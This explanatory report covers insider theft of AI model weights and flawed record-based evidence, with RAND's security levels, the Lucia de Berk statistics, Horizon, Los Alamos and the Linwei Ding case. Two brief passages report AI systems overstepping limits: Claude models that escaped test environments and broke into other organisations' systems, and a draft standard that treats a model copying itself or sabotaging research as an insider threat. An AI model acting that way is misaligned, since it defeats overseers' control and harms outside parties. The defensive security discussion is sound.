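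Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008), in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse*, explain why the last step was wrong. Each multiplication makes the result smaller, so a nurse looks more suspicious the more wards she has worked on. A nurse with an average record on each of 20 wards would get a result of about one in a million. Elffers had also used the data from the children's ward twice, first as the reason to suspect the defendant and then to test that suspicion.

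Two of the paper's four authors had testified for the defence, but other statisticians made similar criticisms. The recalculations vary enormously:

| Calculation | Chance of at least as many incidents |
|---|---|
| Elffers, multiplying the three wards | 1 in 342 million |
| All three wards added together | 1 in 3.8 million |
| Red Cross wards only, added together | 1 in 263 |
| Red Cross wards only, allowing for their different rates | 1 in 45 |
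| All three wards, allowing nurses' rates to differ | 1 in 49 |

The Red Cross figures come from Meester and colleagues, who left out the ward that had first raised suspicion and corrected an error in her number of shifts. Gill and colleagues calculated the one in 49 from Elffers' data, but allowed for some nurses experiencing more incidents than others, for example because they call a doctor sooner. In an early draft they got one in nine by using revised data that left out every incident the court had not attributed to her, but they dropped that version because the omission made no statistical sense.

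The figure of one in 49 is also unreliable, because the model implies that in two-thirds of pairs of nurses, one nurse has at least twice the other's rate, and nobody had measured whether nurses differ that much. Still, the calculation shows that one untested assumption can change an almost impossible event into a mildly unusual one.

#### From the number to the verdict

Elffers told the court that his figure did not prove guilt, but the trial judges wrote that it was extremely improbable that Lucia de Berk had experienced all the incidents by coincidence. Meester and colleagues find that wording ambiguous, but say that the appeal court did commit the prosecutor's fallacy during testimony by two of the researchers. The appeal judges said their verdict did not rest on the statistics. But *Data selection and confounding in the court case of Lucia de Berk* (2007) reports that they dealt with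 eight of the incidents only indirectly, reasoning that she must have been responsible because she had been on duty.

Aart de Vos, a Dutch econometrician, tried using Bayes' rule instead. He started with a chance of one in 100,000 that a nurse was a killer, and chose four likelihood ratios:

- 1/2, because she had never confessed
- 50, for toxic substances in two patients' blood
- 7,000, for the number of incidents in her shifts
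- 5, for a diary entry about giving in to a "compulsion"

Multiplying these ratios gives odds of 8.75 to 1, or a probability of guilt of about 90%. De Vos presented this as too low to convict anyone. Meester and colleagues object that the ratios are little more than guesses, and that he assumed the four facts were independent. His calculation is still useful for showing how much the case depended on the toxicology, without which the probability falls to about 15%.

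The toxicological evidence of poisoning in the case that had started the investigation later failed, and *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* describes this as the key to her exoneration. A court acquitted her in 2010 after a retrial. Better statistics had raised doubts about the conviction, but new medical evidence was needed to overturn it.

Green and colleagues think that part of the pattern arose because the nurse was good at her job. Conscientious nurses check patients more often, so they discover more emergencies. She had quickly earned the qualifications for harder work, and at about the same time the hospital began moving babies with severe genetic conditions from intensive care to her ward. Similarly, if managers at a data centre send their best technician to the machines that fail most, her badge records will place her near more missing and broken parts than anyone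 else.

### What the Royal Statistical Society advises

Green and colleagues make eight recommendations for cases against medical staff. They want investigators to consult qualified statisticians and to take guidance from a panel independent of both the suspect and the employer, since a hospital may prefer to blame one nurse rather than its own staffing decisions. They also want experts who present a small probability in court to explain what it does and doesn't mean, and to state the size of the effect.

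Their main advice on rotas is to compare like with like. In an invented example, 16 suspicious deaths occur on a ward in 15 days, most of them in the morning, and the nurse under suspicion mostly works mornings. If investigators ignore the time of day, the chance of a pattern this strong arising by coincidence is 1.7%, which many scientists would treat as significant. If they account for it, the chance is 38%.

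In the same example, a small bias can change the result. If investigators label two more deaths on the nurse's shifts as suspicious, and two fewer on other shifts, the figure falls from 38% to 3%. It falls to less than 0.1% if they also ignore the time of day. Green and colleagues therefore recommend that the experts who decide which deaths are suspicious should not know who was on duty.

They leave others to judge whether the advice applies outside medicine. A missing chip is simpler in one respect, because an empty slot requires less interpretation than an unexpected death. Alleged sabotage is closer to the hospital cases, because Tian's former colleagues at ByteDance had to decide which of many failed training runs were suspicious. An engineer could have sorted the failures before seeing when Tian had logged in.

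They also advise investigators to treat rota evidence as only a starting point and to look for evidence of motive or of the act itself. If a thorough search finds none where investigators would expect it, that counts in the suspect's favour.

The RSS has since applied the report to a British case. In 2023 a jury convicted Lucy Letby, a neonatal nurse, of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder others. That September, in *The RSS writes to the chair of the Lucy Letby inquiry*, the society warned the public inquiry that it is hard to draw conclusions from clusters of deaths in hospitals.

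Critics focus on a chart that showed Letby on duty at every incident in the charges. According to The Justice Gap, a British legal magazine, the doctor and journalist Phil Hammond counted at least 35 other deaths or collapses that a sound chart would have included. Prosecutors also relied on medical evidence, so a flawed chart alone would not show that she is innocent. The Court of Appeal refused her permission to appeal in 2024, and in 2025 her lawyers asked the commission that reviews possible miscarriages of justice to examine the case.

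The inquiry was set up to examine whether someone should have raised concerns about hospital data sooner, not to settle the dispute over the chart. In July 2024, the society corrected its *RSS statement on the statistical aspects of the Lucy Letby case* on this point, withdrawing an earlier suggestion that the inquiry would look at the use of statistics in trials.

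## The view that one insider should not be able to steal a model at all

Matching records against access lists helps only after a loss. People who put prevention first think this is usually too late for model weights, because even a full confession would not bring back the copies.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites one, or arguably two, irreversible leaks of a model that was among the most capable of its time. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA language model to researchers who applied for it, and about a week later someone posted a copy on a public forum. In January 2024 an employee at a customer of the French AI company Mistral put one of Mistral's models online. Mistral had watermarked the copy, and its chief executive said publicly where the leak had come from, but the model kept circulating. Both companies had given copies to outsiders, so neither case is a theft from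 a secured site.

The risk of being identified may deter an employee who steals for money and plans to stay in the country, but it is less likely to deter one who will be abroad before anyone reads the logs. RAND also warns that recruiters rarely say whom they work for. Some may pose as campaigners for openness when they approach an employee who thinks the company is too secretive. Others ask for a small favour, such as copying one file, and then threaten to report the employee for it. People recruited in these ways could have passed a background check, because they had done nothing wrong at the time.

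Prevention also protects honest staff. If only 20 of a company's 500 employees can copy a model, the other 480 are much less likely to be suspected when a copy turns up elsewhere.

### RAND's five levels

RAND is a US research organisation. Sella Nevo and five colleagues wrote the report after interviewing 32 experts, two of whom specialised in insider threats. They list 38 ways to steal weights, sort attackers into five categories by their resources, and define a security level (SL) for each category. Each level includes the measures in the levels below it.

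| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures against insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Personal accounts, access according to role, a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, physical security keys, logs that nobody can edit, searches for stray copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Caps on the number of people with access, restricted software for using the weights, two-person approval, regular screening |
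| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights in use, no phones near the machines |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network, nobody alone with the machines, frequent inspections, protection of key staff from threats |

SL1 and SL2 include measures that would hinder an insider, but RAND did not design them for that purpose, and it calls insiders one of the biggest risks that remain at SL2. SL3 is the first level that should stop a disgruntled employee. An employee working for a foreign intelligence service may have much more help, so a company worried about that would need SL4 or SL5.

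RAND offers the levels as a guide for security teams rather than a standard that a company can meet. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but agreed much less about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

### What each measure can do

Some measures stop a theft, some reduce the number of people who could have committed it, and others only help investigators afterwards. Many do more than one of these.

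| Measure | Does it stop a lone insider? | Effect on the access pool | Effect on later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people and copies | Only those who lose access | Shrinks it | Leaves fewer file reads to explain |
| Two-person rule | Usually, if the second person checks | Shifts attention to pairs and to people who can bypass the rule | Adds a stated reason and a possible witness |
| Encryption in use | Stops most administrators reading the weights | Shrinks it | Adds little |
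| Limits on outgoing data | Makes copying over the network very slow | Changes little | Makes the copying easier to notice |
| Chips with verifiable identities | Stops a secret swap, not a removal | Shrinks it by dating the loss | Shows which chip is which |
| Inventory by serial number | No | Shrinks it by dating the loss | Identifies a recovered item |
| Screening | Sometimes | Shrinks it slightly | Adds little |
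| Removing leavers' access | Stops theft after departure | Removes leavers | Makes any later use of the account suspicious |
| Separate tamper-evident logs | No, though they may deter | Changes little | Makes the records much harder to dispute |

### Fewer people and fewer copies

At SL3, a developer keeps the weights in a few central places, and researchers cannot make another copy for convenience. RAND would let up to 100 people run their own code on the weights with a cap on the output, up to 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 make copies. Everyone else would use the model through software that returns answers but not the weights.

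Such software is hard to make safe. RAND gives the example of a function that returns the single weight at a given position in the file. One weight is useless to a thief, but someone who calls the function a trillion times can collect the whole model. Security staff therefore have to consider what each function could reveal through repeated use.

A smaller pool of suspects makes other evidence more useful. Suppose investigators know that one of 20 people copied a model, and they find a clue that is ten times more probable if a particular engineer did it than if someone else did. The probability that she is the thief rises from 5% to about 34%. In a pool of 500, the same clue raises it from 0.2% to about 2%.

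The main objection is that restricting access slows research. RAND accepts that many existing tools for debugging models or studying their internal workings need full access to the weights. Some of its experts said that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, but others thought this unnecessary or impractical. RAND expects better software to reduce the conflict between security and research, since researchers lose little if they can run experiments without reading the weights. This is plausible for routine tests, but exploratory research is harder to limit to approved functions because researchers often do not know in advance what they will need.

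### Approval by a second person

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a two-person rule that the company applies to the weights of its Claude models. An employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires after a limited time.

An administrator can still override the settings in approval software. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes enforcing approval by cryptography. One method is to split the decryption key between two people, so that not even an administrator can decrypt a file alone. It also calls for two authorised people to be present in any room that houses the protected network, and for an escort for anyone without the highest clearance.

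Two dishonest people can defeat the rule. If one employee in 1,000 were willing to steal, and the system picked the second person at random, the chance that both were dishonest would be about one in a million. In practice, a thief may choose an accomplice or send the request to a friend who approves everything. Rotating the approvers makes both harder. At SL4, RAND wants guards and electronic checks that would stop even two people together from reaching the machines without further approval.

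People who can bypass the rule are a more persistent problem. Engineers sometimes need emergency access when a system fails at night, and automated accounts run without a person to request approval. RAND warns about "force submit" options, which push a change through without approval, and about other routes to the same files. In May 2025, Anthropic said it still had to reduce the exceptions to its controls and the ways to bypass them. After a theft, investigators should ask for the list of exceptions early, because the people on it could have acted alone.

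### Encryption in use

Encrypting stored files is routine, and RAND expects it even at SL1. Someone who steals an encrypted storage drive can't read the data on it unless they also have the key. But a computer normally has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model, and an administrator with full control of the machine may then be able to read them from memory.

Confidential computing closes this gap by decrypting the weights only inside a protected area of the processor. RAND says this area should generate the decryption key and never release it. It should run only code that reviewers have approved and digitally signed, and that code should be able to return the model's answer but not the weights or the key. The person who maintains the server could then restart it or replace its fan without being able to copy the model. Investigators would turn instead to the people who write and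 approve the code.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported the technique, but in 2024 RAND considered it not yet ready for large-scale use on GPUs. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in March 2026. The protection on Blackwell, a recent generation of Nvidia's AI chips, depends partly on a secure area in the server's main processor. Chipmakers also do not design the commercial versions to resist physical attacks, so the technique is weaker against a technician who can open the server than against an administrator working remotely.

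### Limits on data leaving the site

A model's weights are much larger than the text it normally produces, so a developer can limit the rate of outgoing data to a level that allows ordinary work but makes copying all the weights very slow.

RAND suggests an allowance of 1 gigabyte a month for researchers who run their own code on the weights. At that rate, one person would need about 167 years to copy the 2-terabyte model from the first section. Many models still work well when each weight is compressed to four bits, which would reduce the file to about 500 gigabytes and the time to about 42 years. But 50 researchers who pooled their allowances could copy the compressed file in ten months. RAND advises developers to set limits as if the model were at least ten times smaller than it is, because thieves may find better ways to compress it and even part of a model may be useful.

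SL3 allows software to enforce the limit. SL4 requires hardware, such as a cable that cannot carry more data, so an administrator cannot remove the limit remotely. The data leaving the site each year should total no more than about 5% of the model's size. For the 2-terabyte model that is 100 gigabytes a year, so even the compressed copy would take five years to transfer.

RAND's experts disagreed about this measure more than about most others. Some called it extremely useful and thought it would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. Anthropic's experience partly supports the first group. When it introduced early limits in 2025, it had to work out how data left its systems, and it says this improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. It did not say the limits were already tight enough to stop a theft.

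The drawbacks are clearer for developers who train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping each protected store of weights in a single building and sending any large transfer on encrypted drives. They acknowledge that this could make such training impractical. The drives would also give couriers something worth stealing, although a thief would still need the decryption key.

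A network limit does not stop someone from carrying a drive out in a pocket, so RAND's SL4 includes removing or gluing shut USB ports and banning phones, laptops and memory sticks near the machines. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that an employee can still pass on some valuable research methods from memory in a short conversation, and a thief can read others from a screen.

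### Verifiable chips and serial numbers

A daily inventory by serial number does not prevent theft, but it helps narrow down when a loss happened. RAND also says staff should be able to report a lost device easily and without blame. If an engineer waits a week because she fears punishment, investigators may lose a week of camera footage.

A serial number on a label can be false, and tampered software can report the wrong one. A stronger method is to give each accelerator a secret key during manufacture. The site's software sends the chip a random number, and the chip uses the key to sign a reply, along with a record of the software it started with. The site can check the signature without having the key, and a chip with only a copied label would fail the check.

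Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to identify themselves in this way before they exchange data or receive weights. This would stop an insider from secretly replacing a genuine chip with one designed to leak the model, but not from removing and selling the original, which may work normally in someone else's server. The feature also takes years to introduce, because chipmakers have to design it in before manufacturing starts.

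### Screening staff and removing leavers' access

At SL3, RAND recommends background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. Thiergart and colleagues sort jobs into five sensitivity levels. Everyone would complete a disclosure form based on the one the US government uses for security clearances. For the top two levels, the company would also interview the employee and their referees. The company would repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Both intervals are longer than the six months RAND recommends at SL3, even though Thiergart and colleagues' newer draft aims to stop much more capable attackers.

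Companies can check court records and call referees, but they cannot search intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private screening is enough against a determined state and suggest the government may have to help. Government vetting also misses people. Ana Montes, one of RAND's examples, spied for Cuba from inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade.

Screening can also make honest staff feel distrusted. Under the draft, people at the third sensitivity level would have to report foreign contacts, which would affect a researcher with family in Beijing or Tehran far more than one with no relatives abroad. Staff who raise safety concerns may also worry that the company will use what it learns from screening against them. At SL4, RAND adds occasional integrity tests and monitoring systems that most employees cannot see, though it admits that nobody knows how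 well integrity tests predict misconduct. A two-person rule is probably easier to accept, at least if it applies to managers too, because it does not single anyone out.

Removing leavers' access promptly is less controversial. The simplest method is to connect the personnel records to the account and door systems, so that a departure automatically closes the person's accounts and cancels their badge. The company also has to replace any shared passwords or keys the person knew. At SL3, RAND goes further and recommends that nobody have permanent access. Permissions expire unless someone renews them, so a forgotten account soon becomes useless. The Beijing engineer who deleted 89 terabytes used an old account that still worked.

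However, many people steal before they leave. Yeh, the Nanya engineer, filmed documents in the weeks between his resignation and his last day. If Nanya had removed his access to the restricted office when he resigned, he would have had to find another way in. Zhang, the Apple engineer, took the server two days before he resigned, so removing his access at resignation would have been too late. Employers who do this also lose weeks of work from every honest employee who resigns, and staff may respond by hiding their plans until the last moment.

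### Logs that an administrator cannot rewrite

A common way to make a log tamper-evident is to give each entry a short digital fingerprint, calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone later changes or deletes an entry, the fingerprints after it no longer match.

An administrator with full control of the log could still recalculate all the later fingerprints. To prevent this, the system regularly sends the latest fingerprint, or a copy of the whole log, to a machine run by another team. The administrator would then have to alter records in two places, one of them outside their control. At SL2, RAND already calls for logs that accept new entries but no edits. At SL4, the logs go to a separate network through a device that physically carries data in only one direction.

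These logs do not stop anyone from copying a model, though they may deter staff who know about them. They also miss anything the system does not send them. An administrator might switch off logging before opening a file, so the second team needs an alert whenever entries stop arriving. Investigators would then know when the interruption happened and could ask who was able to cause it.

### Work on the fifth level

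RAND said in 2024 that no organisation could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The most detailed attempt since then is by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. Its technical programme has about 100 participants, including security engineers from leading AI companies. The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

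The standard by Thiergart and colleagues is the group's first draft. They imagine an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They focus on measures that companies must start early, such as constructing shielded buildings and persuading chipmakers to add security features. Within an isolated network, "weight enclaves" would hold the models and run only approved code, and no one could write and test programs there interactively. When an operation involving the weights requires two people's approval, at least one specially cleared custodian would have to take part.

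The draft also treats an AI model that tries to copy itself or sabotage research as a kind of insider threat. Many of the same measures would help, since a limit on outgoing data applies whether a person or a model starts the transfer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) likewise lists model weight security among the interventions for blocking harmful actions by the company's own models.

Cost may be the greatest obstacle. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, argues that each further layer of protection costs much more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to society rather than the company that pays. For example, a company that stops a foreign state from stealing a dangerous model protects many people who are not its customers. The agenda therefore calls for public funding, purchase guarantees or shared facilities. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes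 a national programme covering hardware, software, personnel and buildings. These are proposals, and the standard remains at version 0.1.

### What the companies commit to

Anthropic has given the most detailed account of which insiders its security standard covers. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, when it released Claude Opus 4. The security part of the standard is meant to protect model weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate spies and "basic" insiders. It does not cover sophisticated insiders or those compromised by a state.

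Anthropic classes insiders as basic or sophisticated by their access to the systems that process the weights, not by their skill. A basic insider has neither permanent nor temporary access. A sophisticated insider has permanent access or can request temporary access. The standard therefore covers a recruiter who tries to break into those systems, but it leaves out the people who could most easily steal a model, such as a researcher who can ask for an hour's access as part of her job.

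This exclusion was new. According to the revision history on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the earlier version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company changed the footnote on 14 May 2025, the same month that it activated the standard. The timing suggests that it could not show adequate protection against staff with access to the weights. Its two-person rule covers those staff, since it applies to anyone who requests access, but Anthropic did not promise that the rule would be enough.

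In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It now publishes a roadmap of detailed safety goals and regular reports on the risks from its models. The company can revise those goals, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives the ones it has completed or significantly changed. Anthropic's summaries of three smaller policy updates between April and May 2026 mention no change on insiders.

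OpenAI said in June 2024 that staff needed approval from more than one person to reach storage containing model weights, which resembles Anthropic's two-person rule. It also said that permission to access sensitive resources expired after a set period. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, requires security controls for models that reach its "High" capability threshold. Anthropic's document separates the insiders it covers from those it excludes, but neither of these OpenAI documents does.

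The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security roughly equivalent to RAND's SL2 for models that could give significant help with chemical or biological weapons. It recommends SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for those that could fully automate it. RAND does not design SL2 to stop insiders, so the SL2 recommendation implies no particular protection against them. The company's 2025 paper is more specific and proposes letting fewer people access model weights on their own, but a proposal in a research paper is weaker than a company commitment.

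### Evidence of adoption

Anthropic offers the most evidence of turning plans into working controls. In October 2024 it published a non-binding plan to replace permanent high-level access to weights with access that requires a security key, a reason and a colleague's approval. By May 2025 it reported that this system was in place, along with more than 100 other new controls. It also said that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles. RAND suggests at least 5% or two dozen people, whichever is more, for SL3, so Anthropic met that staffing benchmark if the related roles count.

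The work was still incomplete in 2026. In July Anthropic revealed that Claude models had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that on 31 August the company announced it was reducing the number of human and automated accounts that could reach weights or customer data, blocking outgoing traffic by default on its computing clusters, and temporarily moving 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. These are substantial measures, but they imply that more accounts than necessary still had access 15 months after ASL-3 took effect, and that at least some clusters had allowed outgoing connections by default.

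The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had begun to block internet connections by default, keep some technology on offline computers and control entry to certain rooms by fingerprint. While developing one model, staff had to check that colleagues belonged to the project before discussing it with them in shared offices. This is some evidence that such controls are being adopted, and also shows how secrecy can hinder collaboration.

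Practice elsewhere may be much weaker. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI after RAND's report, the speaker said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. She expected companies to increasingly restrict weights to data centres. Her remark is second-hand, and she named no company. If the remark is accurate, those companies fell short of SL2, which allows weights only on servers, and a thief could have stolen a model by taking a laptop out of the office.

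Outside audits can confirm that a control exists, and Anthropic has had several such audits. An auditor could check that the approval screen for its two-person rule works without learning how many administrators can bypass it. RAND recommends a more direct test at SL4, with a team starting inside the secure environment and trying to get data out. Anthropic's 2025 report mentions simulated attacks, but not whether anyone with an insider's access managed to remove the weights.

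## Whether the item is really missing and the records are right

An accusation based on records assumes that the owner has lost something and that the records are accurate. People who trust matching records expect errors to be rare and unrelated, so they treat agreement between separate systems as a check on each one. People who doubt access evidence reply that a list of people with access is useless if nobody took anything, and that one hidden fault can mislead investigators at every later step. Those who put prevention first want logs that no insider can rewrite, but such logs would also preserve false entries.

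### The Los Alamos disks

On 7 July 2004, staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons research laboratory in New Mexico, could not find two classified computer disks. Researchers had been preparing for experiments, the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported. When a first search failed, the director, Peter Nanos, ordered a wider one. Within three days, the laboratory was requiring escorts for some of the employees who had had access to the disks when they entered the area. Nanos said those involved could lose their jobs.

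He had reason to fear the worst, since two hard drives had gone missing from the same laboratory in 2000. In mid-July he stopped almost all work there. A couple of weeks later, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham stopped work with removable classified media at every Energy Department site, according to Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004).

By mid-August, press reports citing an FBI investigation suggested that the disks had never existed. The Energy Department confirmed this in January 2005. Someone had recorded bar codes for two disks that were never made (Associated Press, *Critical Los Alamos Security Report Released*, 2005).

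The inventory listed two numbers, and the searchers correctly reported that no disks with those numbers were there. The result would have been the same if a spy had taken the disks, so the search did not show whether there had been a theft or a clerical error. The laboratory also had a recent reason to doubt its paperwork. In May it had reported similar material missing, and officials later concluded that staff had destroyed it as planned but recorded this badly, according to Associated Press' *LOS ALAMOS LABORATORY Secret work stops pending inventory* (2004).

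It would have been better to ask early on whether anyone had ever used the disks. A real disk has usually left some trace, such as a computer's record of writing to it or a colleague's memory of what was on it. At an AI company, the equivalent of a disk that nobody ever used is a serial number that appears in the inventory but never in a machine performance record.

The laboratory estimated that the stoppage caused by this mistake cost about $120 million, while the National Nuclear Security Administration, the federal agency that oversees it, estimated about $370 million. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed both figures and considered the true total uncertain. The laboratory also disciplined employees who cannot have taken the disks. Four lost their jobs for security breaches, one resigned under threat of dismissal and seven received formal reprimands, according to a press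 article that Hal9000_sn3, a user of the technology forum Slashdot, quoted in 2005.

During the stoppage, teams identified more than 3,400 security and safety issues, according to GAO (2008). The Energy Department also cut the fee it paid the University of California for running the laboratory, by $5.1 million according to the Los Angeles Times (2005) or $5.8 million according to SpaceWar. The cut was a penalty for poor control of classified material, which was a fair criticism of a laboratory that could not tell whether two of its disks existed. But poor record-keeping also made the inventory a worse basis for suspecting anyone.

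### The Post Office's Horizon system

The error at Los Alamos was discovered within weeks, but faulty records at the British Post Office led to convictions for about 15 years.

Subpostmasters run most British post office branches as small businesses. From 1999 they kept their accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon used each branch's transactions to calculate how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the subpostmaster counted less, the Post Office treated the difference as a debt and often as a theft. As with a missing chip, the evidence of a loss was that a count fell short of a record, and usually nobody had seen any money leave.

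The Post Office secured over 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*. PLC Magazine's *Technology In Disputes* (2025) reports more than 900 since 1999, which probably includes cases brought by other prosecutors. The previous 11 years had only 90. A sevenfold rise in the annual rate could mean that a new system was detecting thefts that paper accounts had missed, or that it was recording losses that had not happened. The Post Office should have tested the second possibility before prosecuting hundreds of people.

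#### How false shortfalls arose

In December 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that Horizon had contained bugs that could make money appear to be missing. One came to light in 2015 at Dalmellington in Scotland. A member of staff tried to record a delivery of £8,000 in cash, but the screen did not move on, so they pressed the Enter key again. Horizon recorded four deliveries, totalling £32,000, so £24,000 appeared to be missing. Fujitsu later found more than a hundred similar errors over five years, most of which staff had corrected at the time.

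Another bug affected about 60 branches in 2010. If a subpostmaster cancelled at a particular point while moving a shortfall into a holding account, the shortfall disappeared from the branch's screen but stayed in the Post Office's central accounts. The subpostmaster could then sign off books that looked balanced and later receive a demand for money.

Fraser also found that Fujitsu staff could add or change entries in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. The people who could have made a suspicious entry therefore included Fujitsu staff hundreds of miles from the branch.

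A rare fault can lead to many false accusations, even in a system that is usually right. Horizon processed most transactions correctly, and the Post Office relied on this when it called the system robust. Suppose a fault created one false shortfall a year for every thousand branches. A year of testing at one branch would almost certainly miss it, but across 14,000 branches it would create 14 false shortfalls a year, or 210 in 15 years. Investigators went to branches because money seemed to be missing there, so they would have seen these failures far more often than anyone who picked branches at random.

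Horizon also undermines the argument that routine logs can be trusted because they were made before anyone was under suspicion. Its records were made that early, which protected them from biased memories, but software bugs could still make them wrong.

#### Why courts presumed the computer right

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred criminal courts in England and Wales from accepting a computer's records as evidence unless someone showed that the machine had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended abolishing the rule because it considered it burdensome and thought that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by someone typing in the wrong data. The Post Office supported the change.

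After Parliament repealed section 69, the courts fell back on an older presumption that a machine was working unless there was evidence that it was not. They had long applied it to devices such as traffic lights and speedometers. A prosecutor could now produce Horizon's figures without first proving that Horizon worked. A defendant who disputed that it worked needed some evidence of a fault, which the Post Office and Fujitsu usually held.

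The Post Office prosecuted Seema Misra, who ran a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, for stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more data from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, but the court refused to order its disclosure. An internal report on a bug that made shortfalls vanish from the screen existed before her trial in October 2010, but the defence did not receive it. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The Court of Appeal overturned her conviction in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds of others in May 2024.

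#### What has happened to the presumption

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The ministry suggested keeping it in some form for evidence that a device merely captures, such as photographs, text messages and video. The presumption would not cover evidence that software generates, so prosecutors might have to prove that the software worked.

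Many records in an insider case would be hard to classify because they combine captured data with information added by software. A camera captures footage, but software adds the time stamp. A door system captures a badge number, then looks up the name in a database that may be out of date.

In *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the Ministry of Justice blamed the wrongful convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and pointed out that changing the presumption would not stop people misleading a court. It also warned that having to prove that every device worked could slow cases down. That worry is reasonable for a drink-driving charge, but less so for a case that depends on one company's accounting software. If the Post Office had been required to prove that Horizon was reliable, its lawyers would have needed to ask Fujitsu about known faults before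 each trial, and hiding the answers would have been harder.

Computer Weekly reports that the barrister Stephen Mason, who has long campaigned on the issue, wants experts to write a code of practice for judges and lawyers and update it regularly. BCS, the professional body for computing in Britain, argued that the presumption no longer suits modern systems.

The call for evidence closed in April 2025, and Keir Starmer's government, which had issued it, ended in 2026. Britain has overturned the convictions but, as far as is publicly known, has not changed the presumption that made them easier to obtain. The first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, covered the human impact and compensation, and left the prosecutions for later. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that a police investigation was still running in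 June 2026.

### Linwei Ding's badge

An accurate record can also mislead. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that an intern used the identification card of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, several times at Google's offices while Ding was in China promoting his start-up. Prosecutors said Ding had arranged this to make it look as if he was at work. The door system correctly recorded that his card was used, but it did not record who was using it.

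#### What he took and how Google found out

According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors first said Ding had copied more than 500 files about Google's AI hardware and software, and later raised the figure to more than 1,000. The uploads to his personal cloud account ran from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023.

Google did not notice these uploads at the time. According to the indictment, Google detected a further upload in early December 2023, while Ding was in China. He told a company investigator that he had saved the files as evidence of his work, and signed a statement saying he had deleted them. He did not mention the earlier uploads. He resigned later that month.

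Google then learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It suspended his access, searched his network activity and found the year of uploads. It also checked camera footage from an entrance, which showed another employee scanning his badge. The FBI searched his home in January 2024 and arrested him that March.

The false badge entries helped to hide his absence but not the copying, since the uploads went to his own account. Camera footage exposed the false entries because it showed the face of the person using the card, which the door system did not record.

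The same trick would matter much more in a hardware theft. Suppose an accelerator disappeared from a locked room while an intern was carrying the badge of an engineer who was abroad. The access pool would include the engineer and might leave out the intern. Investigators often use door records to rule people out, and Ding's case shows that this is risky too. If the record places someone in another building at the time of a theft, a friend may have carried the badge there. Travel records and the location of a laptop's network connection can help settle the question, although someone could lend a laptop too.

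#### The current state of the case

Ding pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers disputed that the material amounted to trade secrets. In January 2026 the jury convicted him on all 14 counts. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of all seven counts of economic espionage but left the seven trade-secret convictions in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

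The judge found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The upload records showed exactly when he copied the files, but he applied to the Chinese talent programme later in 2023, so his application was weak evidence of what he had intended months earlier. The accuracy of the records helped to convict him of taking the files, but it also made the more serious charge harder to prove.

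On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The judge called the theft systematic and brazen, and gave a prison sentence above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. He is appealing. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the US State Department imposed sanctions on his business network in October.

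### Dummy servers in the Supermicro case

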